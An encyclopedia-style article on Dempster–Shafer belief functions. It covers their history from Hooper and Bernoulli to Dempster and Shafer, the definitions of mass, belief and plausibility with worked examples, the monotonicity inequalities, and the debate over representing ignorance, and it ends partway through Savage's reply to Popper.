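# Belief and plausibility functions: representing uncertainty where no single probability is warranted

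## Degrees of belief and propositions that resist a number

The theory of belief functions, often called Dempster–Shafer theory, represents mathematically how far evidence supports the possible answers to a question. It grew out of the statistician Arthur Dempster's papers from the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer gave it its present form in his 1976 book *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*. Where ordinary probability theory gives each proposition one number, belief function theory gives it a degree of belief, which measures how far the evidence supports it, and a plausibility, which measures how far the evidence leaves it open. If the two numbers are equal for every proposition, they are ordinary probabilities. They differ when the evidence is too thin or too coarse to fix a probability, and philosophers and statisticians still disagree about whether a rational person should ever be left without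 one.

### Frames and propositions

Suppose the police know that exactly one of three suspects, Tony, Smith and Dick, robbed a bank (an example from Liu and Yager in *Classic Works of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Belief Functions*). The frame, written Ω, is a finite set of possible answers, exactly one of which is true. Here it is {Tony, Smith, Dick}. A proposition is a subset of the frame, and it is true when it contains the true answer. So "Tony or Dick did it" is the set {Tony, Dick}, and its negation is {Smith}. Three answers give eight subsets, including the empty set, which is never true, and Ω, which is always true. For propositions A and B, "A and B" is the intersection of the two sets, "A or B" is their union, and A implies B exactly when A is a subset of B.

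Choosing the frame takes judgment. In *Two Theories of Probability*, Shafer (1981) wanted to know which part of an old Kansas house was older, the section with a concrete floor or the section with an oak one. The evidence depended on two other questions: whether a partition between the sections rested on the concrete floor, and whether that partition had once been the outside wall. The three questions, each with two possible answers, give eight combinations. Shafer rejected one as too fantastic, since builders would have had to jack up a standing wall and pour concrete underneath it, and kept a frame of seven. He had thought of a separate foundation under the partition only while looking for evidence, so the frame depended partly on the evidence. He could also have made the frame finer, because any possibility can be divided into more specific ones.

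### The axioms and the Bayesian claim

A precise probability P gives every proposition a number, subject to three axioms due to the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov:

- P(A) ≥ 0 for every proposition A.
- P(Ω) = 1.
- If A and B cannot both be true, then P(A ∪ B) = P(A) + P(B).

The last of these is additivity, which causes nearly all the problems discussed below. A proposition A and its negation ¬A cannot both be true, and together they cover the whole frame, so P(A) + P(¬A) = P(Ω) = 1. Any belief not assigned to A must therefore be assigned to ¬A. Someone who gives "Smith did it" 0.3 must give "Tony or Dick did it" 0.7, even if the 0.3 was low only because there was so little evidence.

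Additivity also requires the 0.7 to be the sum of a probability for Tony and a probability for Dick, so a precise probability always divides the 0.7 between them, even if the evidence doesn't distinguish the two.

On the orthodox Bayesian view, a rational person has exactly one such number for every proposition in the frame, and the numbers obey the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* states that this is a norm for an ideal believer and a poor description of actual people. Defenders of the view base their arguments on betting losses (discussed in a later section) and on the accuracy of beliefs.

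Critics say that expressing a degree of belief as a single number is falsely precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses the example of the proposition that the Earth's surface will have warmed by over four degrees on average by 2080. If 0.75 seems a reasonable degree of belief, why not 0.75001? Everyone admits that real people cannot produce such digits, but they disagree about why. A Bayesian blames limited computing power and limited insight into one's own mind. The critic thinks that a believer with neither limitation could still lack the number, because the evidence does not determine one. The philosopher Mark Kaplan goes further and says that, in such cases, someone who attaches a definite number to every hypothesis is "not giving evidence its due". Isaac Levi, another philosopher on the critics' side, similarly described people who know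 their own minds perfectly well but decline to name a figure because any figure would be arbitrary on the evidence.

### Three reasons for having no number

"The evidence does not determine a number" covers more than one situation, and it helps to keep them apart.

Sometimes there is no evidence for or against a proposition. Kerkvliet and Meester (2017), in *A behavioral interpretation of belief functions*, give the example of whether a certain man is the father of a child. They think it more reasonable to start with zero belief both that he is the father and that he is not. The axioms of probability forbid this because the two numbers must sum to 1.

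In other cases the evidence is real but supports only a less specific proposition. A witness who lives near the bank saw a big person there around the time of the robbery, and both Tony and Dick are big. Her sighting supports "Tony or Dick" but gives no way to divide that support between them.

Belief functions are a tool for representing unspecific information, which is easy to confuse with vague information. The statement that a coin's bias towards heads lies somewhere between 2/3 and 1 is definite but unspecific, whereas "about 2/3" is specific but vague.

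Finally, somebody may have assigned probabilities to some propositions but not to the one in question. A model of a fair die gives each face probability 1/6, but has no number for "the die shows six and stops in the left half of the table". The model implies only that such a number would lie between 0 and 1/6.

This last gap is in the model and need not be in the evidence, since there might be excellent records of where dice stop on that table. Shafer (2021), in *Comment*, describes how the statisticians Ruobin Gong and Xiao-Li Meng use gaps of this sort to explain old paradoxes about conditional probability, by adding new events to a precise model without adding probabilities for them. A Bayesian can easily concede the gap, because it may still be possible to extend the assignment. The other two cases are harder to concede, because there the critic argues that the evidence doesn't warrant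 any particular extension. Those two cases are formally similar, since evidence with no bearing on the question supports only the whole frame, which is the least specific proposition.

### Witnesses, pallor and the eighteenth century

The practice of giving numbers for and against a proposition that don't sum to 1 is older than the Bayesian view. Shafer recounts in *The Significance of Jacob Bernoulli's Ars Conjectandi for the Philosophy of Probability* that in the 1680s a probability was an argument in favour of something, not a number. The mathematics of games of chance existed then, but it dealt with fair prices and did not use the word "probability".

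The English cleric George Hooper was among the first to put figures on testimony, in a 1689 tract against papal infallibility. Ten years later he repeated the rules in a short anonymous paper, *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony*, using the example of witnesses who each give "five sixths of certainty". If one witness passes the story to another, the second witness's report gives 5/6 of 5/6, or 25/36, of certainty. If both vouch for the event independently, the first leaves 1/6 of certainty missing and the second supplies 5/6 of that, so 1/36 is missing and the total is 35/36.

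On the modern reading, the missing 1/36 is the chance that neither witness is reliable, in which case the event may or may not have happened. It gives no support to the claim that the event did not happen. Shafer (1986), in *The combination of evidence*, accordingly treats Hooper's rule as the simplest non-Bayesian way of combining evidence. But when a long chain of reporters has reduced the certainty to a half, Hooper calls it an even bet whether the report is true, which treats the shortfall as a chance that the report is false. The 1699 paper therefore uses the arithmetic of belief functions but doesn't interpret it consistently.

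Jacob Bernoulli's *The Art of Conjecturing*, published posthumously in 1713, defines probability as a degree of certainty, differing from certainty as a part differs from the whole. Its fourth part distinguishes mixed arguments from pure ones. In Bernoulli's example, a man has been stabbed in a crowd, and reliable witnesses say the killer wore a black cloak. Gracchus and three others are wearing one. The cloak is a mixed argument because it proves Gracchus guilty in one case out of four and innocent in the other three. Later, Gracchus turns pale under questioning. The pallor is a pure argument because it proves guilt if it comes from a guilty conscience but proves nothing if it comes from anything else, since a murderer too can turn pale for some other reason. In Liu and Yager's restatement, the pallor yields a belief in guilt below 1 and a belief in innocence of exactly 0.

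Two independent arguments, each with five favourable cases out of six, combine differently depending on whether they are pure or mixed. If they are pure, Bernoulli's rule agrees with Hooper's and gives 35/36. If they are mixed, the sixth case in each counts against the conclusion, so the odds multiply to 25 to 1 and the result is 25/26.

Bernoulli also allowed the degrees of certainty of a thing and its contrary to sum to more than 1. With strong pure arguments on both sides, a thing might have 2/3 of certainty and its contrary 3/4. In the modern theory, belief in a proposition and belief in its negation can sum to less than 1 but never to more. Bernoulli's non-additive probabilities are often cited as the ancestor of belief functions, a description that fits the pallor example much better than this one.

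These ideas did not catch on. Abraham de Moivre, whose *Doctrine of Chances* (1718) set the pattern for later textbooks, adopted the word "probability" but left out the rules for combining arguments. A few philosophically minded writers, including J. H. Lambert, kept using those rules until Laplace developed Bayesian replacements late in the eighteenth century. By then additivity had come to seem an obvious property of rational belief.

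### The doubters

Some writers still doubted that every proposition could be given a numerical probability. In 1767 the mathematician Jean d'Alembert divided the art of conjecture into three parts. The first was games of chance, where one can count cases, and the second was matters such as insurance, where experience gives approximate ratios. The third was a large remainder, including physics, history, medicine, law and business, where demonstration is rare or impossible. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, Shafer (2016) recalls that Augustin Cournot's 1843 book treated some probabilities as objective and others as subjective, and held that some propositions might have no numerical probability. Shafer read it as a doctoral student unpersuaded by the schools of the day and found it "fresh and full of common sense".

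In his *Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes took probability to be a logical relation between propositions and held that many such relations have no numerical value. He also held that some pairs of probabilities cannot be ranked, writing that between them "no comparison of magnitude is possible" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*). So A may be neither more probable than B, nor less probable, nor equally probable. Giving each a single number cannot represent this, because any two numbers can be ranked.

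According to Shafer, both Kolmogorov, who formulated the axioms of probability, and the statistician R. A. Fisher stated explicitly that not every event has a probability. The axioms only constrain the probabilities that exist. Bayesians make the additional claim that every proposition has one.

### Dempster, and what Shafer changed

Dempster came to the subject from a technical problem in statistics. Fisher had tried to derive probabilities for an unknown quantity from the data alone, without prior probabilities, and had suggested that for discrete data the answers might have to be intervals. Dempster worked this out in the late 1960s. In *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping* (1967), he showed how a probability on one set of possibilities carries over to another set when each member of the first is compatible with several members of the second.

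Suppose there is a 0.6 probability that the bank witness's testimony is reliable. If it is, the robber is Tony or Dick; otherwise, the robber could be Tony, Dick or Smith. The lower probability of "Tony or Dick" is then 0.6, the probability that must be assigned to it, and the upper probability is 1, the most that could be. The lower and upper probabilities are 0 and 1 for Tony alone, and 0 and 0.4 for Smith.

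Dempster seems more likely to have got this from Fisher than from Bernoulli. He did write the preface to *Translations from James Bernoulli* (Sung, 1966), an English translation of the fourth part of Bernoulli's book made at Harvard. But the preface is mostly about Bernoulli's limit theorem and does not mention pure arguments or non-additive numbers.

Shafer heard Dempster lecture at Harvard in 1971 and spent that summer studying Dempster's papers. Dempster had described the two numbers as bounds on degrees of knowledge but still called them probabilities. Shafer wanted to reserve the word "probability" for objective chance and build a separate theory around the word "belief". In this theory, a person divides one unit of belief, giving some portions to single answers and others to groups of answers, and doesn't have to divide a group's portion among its members. Shafer took certain inequalities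 that Dempster had noticed as properties of lower probabilities and made them axioms for belief (given in the next section). A belief function no longer had to come from an underlying probability, and precise probabilities became a special case.

Shafer also proved that every function satisfying the new axioms can be represented by a mapping from an underlying probability, much as in Dempster's construction, so he mainly changed the theory's starting point and what its numbers mean. These changes still mattered in practice. The term "lower probability" suggests that there is a true probability somewhere above the number, and Liu and Yager report that Shafer dropped the term because of the confusion it had caused. The new starting point also took the theory beyond statistics to ordinary evidence, such as testimony and the stubs of old rafters in an attic.

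Shafer expected less of his theory than Bayesians expect of theirs. When the psychologist Amos Tversky asked whether its rules were meant to describe how people reason or prescribe how they should, Shafer answered that they did neither. He said they were a calculus for weighing evidence that might or might not give persuasive results on a given problem.

### Reading the two numbers

Part of the evidence about the Kansas house was an elderly neighbour's hesitant recollection that it had once been the office of a small quarry. Shafer had no reason to think this false but had little confidence in the neighbour's memory. He gave the story a degree of belief of 0.2 and its denial 0, so the story's plausibility is 1.

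Belief measures how strongly the evidence supports the proposition itself, excluding evidence that supports only a weaker claim. Plausibility measures how much room the evidence leaves for the proposition to be true, and it falls below 1 only when there is evidence against the proposition. A belief of 0.2 with a plausibility of 1 therefore means a little support and no opposing evidence. If both were 0.2, the support would be just as slight, but there would also be strong evidence that the house was never a quarry office. Someone who has not yet talked to the neighbour and knows nothing either way would have a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1.

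## Mass, belief and plausibility: definitions and inequalities

Shafer gives the story about the quarry office a belief of 0.2 and a plausibility of 1. Both numbers come from a single division of belief. The story gets 0.2, and the other 0.8 goes to the whole frame without favouring any answer in it. A mass function specifies such a division, and every degree of belief and plausibility in the theory is calculated from one.

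### Dividing one unit of belief

A mass function m gives each subset of the frame a number from 0 to 1, subject to two conditions:

- m(∅) = 0.
- The masses of all the subsets add up to 1.

The mass m(A) is the share of belief that supports A but nothing more specific. A subset with positive mass is a focal set. For the witness outside the bank, the focal sets are {Tony, Dick}, with mass 0.6, and the whole frame, with mass 0.4.

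The philosopher Bas van Fraassen pictured a precise probability as mud heaped on a Venn diagram, with the share of mud on each region equal to that region's probability. *Respecting evidence* (Smith, 2022) adapts the picture to mass functions. It replaces the mud with a metal rod of unit mass, and the diagram with a set of scales that has one pan for every non-empty subset. The believer cuts the rod into pieces and puts them in the pans.

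Six possible answers have 63 nonempty subsets that could receive mass, but Smith notes that most usually receive none. A fair die needs six nonzero masses, one for each face, just as it needs six ordinary probabilities. If the evidence shows only that the culprit is twice as likely to be a man as a woman, two masses are enough, one for the set of male suspects and one for the set of female suspects.

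The degree of belief in a proposition measures how far the evidence supports it. It is the proposition's own mass plus the mass on every more specific proposition that implies it, because evidence that Tony did it is also evidence that Tony or Dick did it. Mass alone is not a degree of belief, since in the bank case Ω has less mass than {Tony, Dick}, although Ω is certain and "Tony or Dick" is not.

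### Belief and plausibility as sums of masses

This gives the two definitions:

Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over all B ⊆ A

Pl(A) = the sum of m(B) over all B with A ∩ B ≠ ∅

Bel(A) is the total mass on sets that lie inside A, and Pl(A) is the total mass on sets that overlap A. Smets (2000), in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, calls Bel(A) "justified" support and Pl(A) "potential" support. The mass on a focal set that lies partly inside A and partly outside doesn't support A now, but it would if later evidence ruled out the part outside A.

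Belief and plausibility satisfy Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(¬A) for any proposition A. Every focal set either overlaps A or lies entirely inside ¬A. The sets that overlap A have total mass Pl(A), and the rest have total mass Bel(¬A). Since the masses of all focal sets add up to 1, Pl(A) + Bel(¬A) = 1.

For any set A, Bel(A) ≤ Pl(A). A non-empty set inside A must overlap A, so any mass that counts towards Bel(A) also counts towards Pl(A). The difference between them is the mass on focal sets with some answers in A and some outside. These sets lie inside neither A nor ¬A, so their mass is missing from the sum of the two beliefs, and Bel(A) + Bel(¬A) ≤ 1. The same mass counts towards both Pl(A) and Pl(¬A), so Pl(A) + Pl(¬A) ≥ 1.

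Both proofs rely on the condition m(∅) = 0. Smets drops it in the transferable belief model, his version of the theory, where mass on the empty set can measure how far the sources contradict each other. *Introduction to the theory of belief functions* (Pichon, 2025) also allows mass on the empty set. Bel(A) then excludes that mass, Bel(Ω) can be less than 1, and the link between the functions becomes Pl(A) = Bel(Ω) − Bel(¬A). What follows keeps Shafer's condition that m(∅) = 0.

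### An urn with 90 balls

An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random. *Introduction to belief functions* (Denœux, 2017) takes this example from Daniel Ellsberg's paradox about how people choose between bets on the colours.

The frame is {red, black, yellow}. The urn's contents warrant a mass of 1/3 on {red} and 2/3 on {black, yellow}. Nothing warrants dividing the 2/3 between black and yellow, so it stays on the pair.

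| Proposition | m | Bel | Pl |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {red} | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| {black} | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| {yellow} | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| {red, black} | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| {red, yellow} | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| {black, yellow} | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Ω | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Red gets an ordinary probability, because its belief and plausibility are both 1/3. Black gets a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 2/3. In this example, these values match the smallest and largest possible proportions of black balls, since the urn may hold none and can't hold more than sixty. At least thirty of the ninety balls are red or black, and perhaps all are, so "red or black" has a belief of 1/3 and a plausibility of 1.

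The beliefs are not additive. Black and yellow each have belief 0, but "black or yellow" has belief 2/3. Smith regards this as only a symptom and argues that the two theories really differ in whether evidence can put some belief directly on a set of several answers.

### When the focal sets overlap

The urn is a fairly simple example because its two focal sets have no answer in common. Its masses are therefore ordinary probabilities for a coarser question, whether the ball is red. A Bayesian could answer that question without answering the finer one.

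When focal sets overlap, there may be no coarser question for which the masses give a single probability for each answer. Denœux (2021), in *Uncertainty Analysis using Belief Functions*, gives a mass function on a frame {a, b, c} in which every non-empty subset is a focal set. Adding up the masses gives the beliefs and plausibilities.

| Proposition | m | Bel | Pl |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
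| {a} | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| {b} | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| {c} | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| {a, b} | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| {a, c} | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| {b, c} | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Ω | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |

For instance, Bel({a, b}) is 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.35. Its plausibility is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85, because {c}, which has mass 0.15, is the only focal set that doesn't overlap {a, b}.

Answer c has a higher belief than a (0.15 against 0.10), but a has a higher plausibility (0.70 against 0.65). This is because more of the evidence supports c specifically, while more of the unspecific evidence is compatible with a. So it may be unclear which of two propositions the evidence favours, even though each has definite belief and plausibility values.

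### Inequalities in place of additivity

For a precise probability, additivity implies an equation for any two propositions, whether or not they can both be true:

P(A ∪ B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A ∩ B)

The last term corrects for counting the overlap twice. A belief function satisfies only an inequality:

Bel(A ∪ B) ≥ Bel(A) + Bel(B) − Bel(A ∩ B)

For three propositions, the inequality is:

Bel(A ∪ B ∪ C) ≥ Bel(A) + Bel(B) + Bel(C) − Bel(A ∩ B) − Bel(A ∩ C) − Bel(B ∩ C) + Bel(A ∩ B ∩ C)

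The general version follows the same pattern for propositions A₁, …, Aₙ. Add their beliefs, subtract the beliefs in all the intersections of two, add the beliefs in all the intersections of three, and so on with alternating signs. In symbols:

Bel(A₁ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ) ≥ Σ (−1)^(|I|+1) Bel(⋂ of Aᵢ for i in I), summed over all non-empty I ⊆ {1, …, n}

Again, a precise probability satisfies this with an equals sign.

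The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* arranges these conditions in order of strength. It starts with a capacity, a set function that runs from 0 to 1 and never decreases when a proposition is weakened. A capacity is superadditive if the value of "A or B" is at least the sum of the separate values whenever A and B are incompatible. It is 2-monotone if it satisfies the two-proposition inequality for all pairs, and n-monotone if it satisfies the inequality for n propositions. Each n-monotone capacity with n > 2 is also (n − 1)-monotone. A capacity that is n-monotone for every n is totally monotone. The mathematician Gustave Choquet studied such capacities in the 1950s, and Shafer later took total monotonicity as the axiom for belief.

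The inequalities are rather opaque as an axiom. Smets concedes that their meaning is obvious only for two propositions, and explains them in terms of the masses. This explanation works for any number of propositions, as follows.

We can count how often the mass of a single focal set F appears on each side of the inequality. Let k be the number of propositions A₁, …, Aₙ that contain F.

- If k = 0, the mass of F never appears on the right. It appears on the left if F lies inside the union, and otherwise not at all.
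- If k is at least 1, then F lies inside the union, so its mass appears once on the left. On the right it appears k times among the single propositions, is subtracted once for each pair of those k propositions, added back once for each triple, and so on. The total is k − C(k, 2) + C(k, 3) − …, where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from k. This total is always 1, by the binomial expansion of (1 − 1)ᵏ = 0.

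The mass of F therefore cancels unless F lies inside the union but not inside any single proposition. The left side exceeds the right by the total mass on such sets, which cannot be negative because no mass is negative.

In the example with a, b and c, the union of the propositions {a, b} and {a, c} has belief 1, and the right side of the inequality is 0.35 + 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.80. The difference of 0.20 is the total mass on {b, c} and Ω, the two focal sets contained in neither proposition. Adding {b, c} as a third proposition raises the right side to 0.90, and the remaining difference of 0.10 is the mass on Ω.

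The same counting explains why a precise probability gives equality. If all the mass is on single answers, no mass is left over, because any single answer in the union belongs to at least one of the propositions.

### Recovering the masses

Someone who has only the list of beliefs can work out the masses. For a single answer, the mass equals the belief. For a pair, it is the belief in the pair minus the beliefs in its two members. The general formula is:

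m(A) = Σ (−1)^|A∖B| Bel(B), summed over all B ⊆ A

Here |A∖B| is the number of answers in A that are not in B. For the whole frame {a, b, c} in the last table, the formula gives 1 − (0.35 + 0.55 + 0.30) + (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.15) = 0.10, as it should.

The formula works because each Bel(B) is a sum of masses, so the mass of a set C inside A appears once for every set B that contains C and lies inside A. If C is smaller than A, half of those sets B differ from A by an even number of answers and half by an odd number, so the positive and negative terms cancel. Only the mass of A is left. This operation is Möbius inversion, and m is the Möbius transform of Bel.

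The mass function is therefore unique, and each of m, Bel and Pl determines the other two. One can also recover m from the plausibilities by substituting 1 − Pl(¬B) for Bel(B). Denœux calls the three functions facets of the same information and sometimes uses "belief function" for any of them.

All this assumes that one knows the belief in every proposition. Smets considers someone who wants to adopt another person's opinion but knows only that this other person gives {a} a belief of 0.3 and {b, c} a belief of 0.5. Many belief functions fit these two numbers. Smets recommends mass 0.3 on {a}, 0.5 on {b, c} and the remaining 0.2 on the whole frame, because this gives every proposition the smallest belief consistent with them. This choice follows the principle of minimal commitment, under which no proposition should receive more support than the evidence justifies.

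Möbius inversion also shows that a capacity is totally monotone exactly when its masses are all non-negative. The formula applies to any capacity, whether or not it came from a mass function. The resulting numbers always add up to 1 and reproduce the capacity when summed over subsets, but some may be negative. If none is negative, they form a mass function, and the counting argument shows that the capacity is totally monotone.

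For the converse, suppose that a capacity is totally monotone, and let A be a set of two or more answers. The propositions formed by removing a single answer from A have A as their union, and their intersections are the smaller subsets of A. If we apply the general inequality to these propositions and move every term to the left, the left side is the inversion formula for m(A), so m(A) ≥ 0. If A has just one answer, its mass equals its value under the capacity, which is also nonnegative.

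Grabisch (2008), in *Belief functions on lattices*, credits this equivalence to Shafer. One can therefore define a belief function by either the inequalities or the masses. The proof never uses more propositions than there are answers in A, so on a frame with n answers (n at least 2), an n-monotone capacity is totally monotone.

### Why two propositions are not enough

The two-proposition inequality is the only one with an obvious meaning, but it is not sufficient, even on a frame with only three answers. A counterexample is the capacity v that assigns 0 to each single answer, 1/2 to each pair, and 1 to the whole frame.

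For two propositions, the inequality is hardest to satisfy when they are two different pairs, such as {a, b} and {a, c}. Their union is the whole frame and they share only a, so the inequality requires 1 ≥ 1/2 + 1/2 − 0, which holds with equality. It also holds for every other choice of two propositions, so v is 2-monotone.

Now take all three pairs. Any two of them share a single answer, which has value 0, and no answer belongs to all three. The three-proposition inequality therefore requires:

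1 ≥ 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 − 0 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 3/2

This is false, so v is not a belief function. Inversion gives a mass of 0 to each single answer and 1/2 to each pair. The three pairs' masses sum to 3/2, so the whole frame would need a negative mass, 1 − 3/2 = −1/2, to make the total 1.

Chateauneuf and Jaffray (2008) show more generally how to recognise n-monotone capacities from their Möbius transforms. The two-proposition inequality can hold even when a mass is negative. For any set A containing two answers x and y, the two propositions can be A without x and A without y. The inequality then requires only that the masses on all subsets of A containing both x and y sum to at least 0. For v, with A the whole frame Ω, these subsets are {x, y} and Ω. Their masses are 1/2 and −1/2, which sum to 0, so the inequality holds despite the negative mass on Ω.

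If each pair has the value t instead of 1/2, with single answers still at 0 and the whole frame at 1, the mass on the frame becomes 1 − 3t.

| Condition on the capacity | Values of t that satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Superadditive | t ≤ 1 |
| Two-proposition inequality | t ≤ 1/2 |
| Three-proposition inequality (belief function) | t ≤ 1/3 |

So a capacity with t = 0.6 is superadditive but not 2-monotone, and one with t = 0.4 is 2-monotone but not a belief function.

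A critic of total monotonicity can defend v as a sensible state of opinion, because its value for each proposition is the lowest that any member of a certain set of probabilities gives it. Wagner (2013), in *Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization*, writes that although people disagree about what counts as a lower probability, "no one would maintain" that the totally monotone ones are the only ones. *Upper Entropy for 2-Monotone Lower Probabilities* (2026) likewise treats belief functions as a special case of a wider class.

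The case for the higher inequalities therefore depends on the idea of dividing up belief. If a person's opinion consists of portions of one unit, each supporting some proposition, no portion can be −1/2, so the inequalities must hold. There is no obvious reason to reject v if the numbers are only lower bounds on a probability. Shafer's axioms thus suit a theory of evidential support better than a general theory of lower bounds.

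### The inequalities reversed

Plausibility functions satisfy similar inequalities with unions and intersections exchanged and the direction reversed:

Pl(A ∩ B) ≤ Pl(A) + Pl(B) − Pl(A ∪ B)

To derive this, apply the two-proposition inequality for belief to ¬A and ¬B, and replace each belief by 1 minus the plausibility of the negation. The same substitution gives the version for three propositions:

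Pl(A ∩ B ∩ C) ≤ Pl(A) + Pl(B) + Pl(C) − Pl(A ∪ B) − Pl(A ∪ C) − Pl(B ∪ C) + Pl(A ∪ B ∪ C)

In general:

Pl(A₁ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ) ≤ Σ (−1)^(|I|+1) Pl(⋃ of Aᵢ for i in I), summed over all non-empty I ⊆ {1, …, n}

Denœux calls a function that satisfies all of these inequalities "completely alternating". The plausibility functions are exactly the completely alternating functions with Pl(∅) = 0 and Pl(Ω) = 1.

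Here too, the two sides differ by an amount of mass. For two propositions A and B, this is the mass on sets that overlap both A and B but not their intersection. In the urn, black and yellow each have plausibility 2/3, and so does "black or yellow". The right side is therefore 2/3 + 2/3 − 2/3 = 2/3, while the left side is 0 because no ball is both colours. The difference is the mass on {black, yellow}, which counts towards the plausibility of each colour.

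For incompatible propositions, the inequality implies that the plausibility of "A or B" is at most the sum of the separate plausibilities. The sum is usually larger, because the same unspecific evidence can count toward the plausibility of both A and B.

### Special cases

A mass function is Bayesian if all its focal sets are singletons (sets with one answer). Belief and plausibility are then equal for every proposition, and both are the sum of the masses of the answers in it. Every precise probability on a finite frame arises this way. Conversely, if Bel and Pl are equal for each individual answer, the mass function must be Bayesian, because a focal set with two or more answers would add its mass to the plausibility of each answer but not to the belief in any of them.

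A simple support function represents evidence of limited strength that points to one proposition. It puts mass s on a set A, which is smaller than the whole frame Ω, and the remaining 1 − s on Ω. Belief is 1 for Ω, s for any other proposition that A implies, and 0 for the rest. Plausibility is 1 for any proposition that overlaps A and 1 − s for any non-empty proposition that doesn't.

In another example, from Pichon, a country expects an attack on one of five targets: two cities and three military bases. An ally reports that the target is either the first base or the first city, but the communication link is broken with probability 0.1. The set of those two targets therefore gets mass 0.9, and the whole frame gets 0.1. "The first or second base" has belief 0 and plausibility 1, since the report is consistent with it but doesn't imply it. "The second base or the second city" also has belief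 0, but its plausibility is only 0.1, because it can be true only if the link was broken.

As s falls to 0, a simple support function approaches the vacuous belief function, which has m(Ω) = 1. Under the vacuous function, every proposition other than Ω has belief 0, and every non-empty proposition has plausibility 1. A Bayesian mass function must put all its mass on single answers, so it cannot come close to the vacuous function unless the frame has only one answer.

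At the other extreme, all the mass may go to one set A, so that the evidence establishes A for certain and nothing more specific. Denœux calls such a mass function logical, and the vacuous one is the case A = Ω. Every mass function is a weighted average of logical ones. The urn's mass function, for example, gives weight one third to "certainly red" and two thirds to "certainly black or yellow". It follows that averaging two belief functions gives another belief function, and *Visions of a generalized probability theory* (2018) uses this result to study belief functions geometrically. On a frame with three answers, the belief functions form a six-dimensional solid with seven corners, one for each non-empty subset. The precise probabilities form the triangle whose corners correspond to the three single answers.

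Simple support functions also belong to the wider class of consonant belief functions, whose focal sets are nested, each inside the next. For these, Bel(A ∩ B) is the smaller of Bel(A) and Bel(B). If the focal sets are listed from smallest to largest, those inside A form an initial stretch of the list, as do those inside B, and the sets inside both form the shorter of the two stretches. Consonant evidence can support sets that differ in how specific they are, but never two incompatible sets. The urn's evidence is not consonant, because neither {red} nor {black, yellow} lies inside the other.

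### Infinite frames

On an infinite frame, the masses may not exist. Suppose that a number between 0 and 1 is chosen at random, with all values equally likely. This precise probability satisfies every inequality for belief, but each single number has probability 0, so single answers have no positive masses to add up. Shafer (1979), in *Allocations of Probability*, starts from total monotonicity and proves a substitute for the mass function. Each proposition gets a portion of an underlying probability, and the portion for "A and B" is the overlap between the portions for A and B. Infinite frames also require decisions about limits and about which subsets count as propositions, and Shafer gives conditions for extending a belief function from a limited collection of subsets to all of them. Smith argues that a theory of rational belief can avoid these complications, since a person can distinguish,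 and care about the differences between, only finitely many outcomes. A thermometer reads to a fixed number of decimal places, and the frame for a temperature can stop there too. Smith allows that some readers will find this contentious, and statisticians who work with continuous quantities still need the infinite theory.

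## Total ignorance and the argument against a point value

The vacuous belief function puts all the mass on the whole frame. Its defenders claim that it is the right state of opinion for someone with no evidence, and that no precise probability can represent that state.

A Bayesian who knows nothing about a strangely bent coin that nobody has tossed can't express this ignorance by giving heads a probability of 0, because tails would then get 1, as Seidenfeld (1981) recalls in *Statistical Evidence and Belief Functions*. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, adds that conditioning on new evidence never raises a probability of 0, so someone who represented ignorance this way could never recover from it. The obvious alternative is to give heads and tails 1/2 each. This follows the rule Keynes named the principle of indifference, under which several outcomes should get the same degree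 of belief if there are no grounds for preferring any of them. The case for the vacuous function consists mostly of objections to using this rule to pick a probability.

### Two coins with the same probability

Suppose one coin has landed heads in about half of a very long series of tosses, and nobody has examined another. Equal division gives heads on the next toss a probability of 1/2 for the unexamined coin, and the record of tosses gives the same number for the tested one. In 1958 the philosopher Karl Popper turned this into an argument against treating probabilities as degrees of rational belief, which he called the paradox of ideal evidence. Stigler (2024), in *Bayesian issues in the 1950s*, reproduces it. In outline:

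1. Before anyone tosses a certain penny, the probability that a particular future toss will land heads is 1/2.
2. After a million tosses, with the number of heads within 20 of 500,000, that probability is still 1/2.
3. Evidence that leaves the probability of a proposition unchanged is irrelevant to it.
4. So the million tosses are irrelevant to how strongly one should believe that the coin will land heads.

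Using belief functions means rejecting step 1, which avoids this conclusion. For the unexamined coin, all the mass is on {heads, tails}, so heads has belief 0 and plausibility 1. For the tested coin, heads and tails have mass 1/2 each, so heads has belief 1/2 and plausibility 1/2. With weaker evidence of fairness, heads and tails might have mass 0.4 each, with the remaining 0.2 on {heads, tails}, which gives heads a belief of 0.4 and a plausibility of 0.6.

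The gap between belief and plausibility shows how much belief the evidence leaves uncommitted, and a precise probability has no such gap. The philosopher Franz Huber, cited on this point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, takes the Bayesian view to imply that evidence always settles how to divide belief between a proposition and its negation. In *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes’s “Weight of Arguments”*, Peden likewise uses the degree of imprecision to measure the amount of evidence, in reply to Popper.

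Bayesians have an answer, however. In March 1958 the statistician L. J. Savage wrote to Popper that he saw no paradox, because the two coins give different probabilities for longer runs. Two heads in a row have probability 1/4 for the tested coin but not for the unexamined one. Stigler explains that a Bayesian who doesn't know a coin's chance of heads has a probability distribution over its possible values, and that Popper considered only the mean of this distribution.

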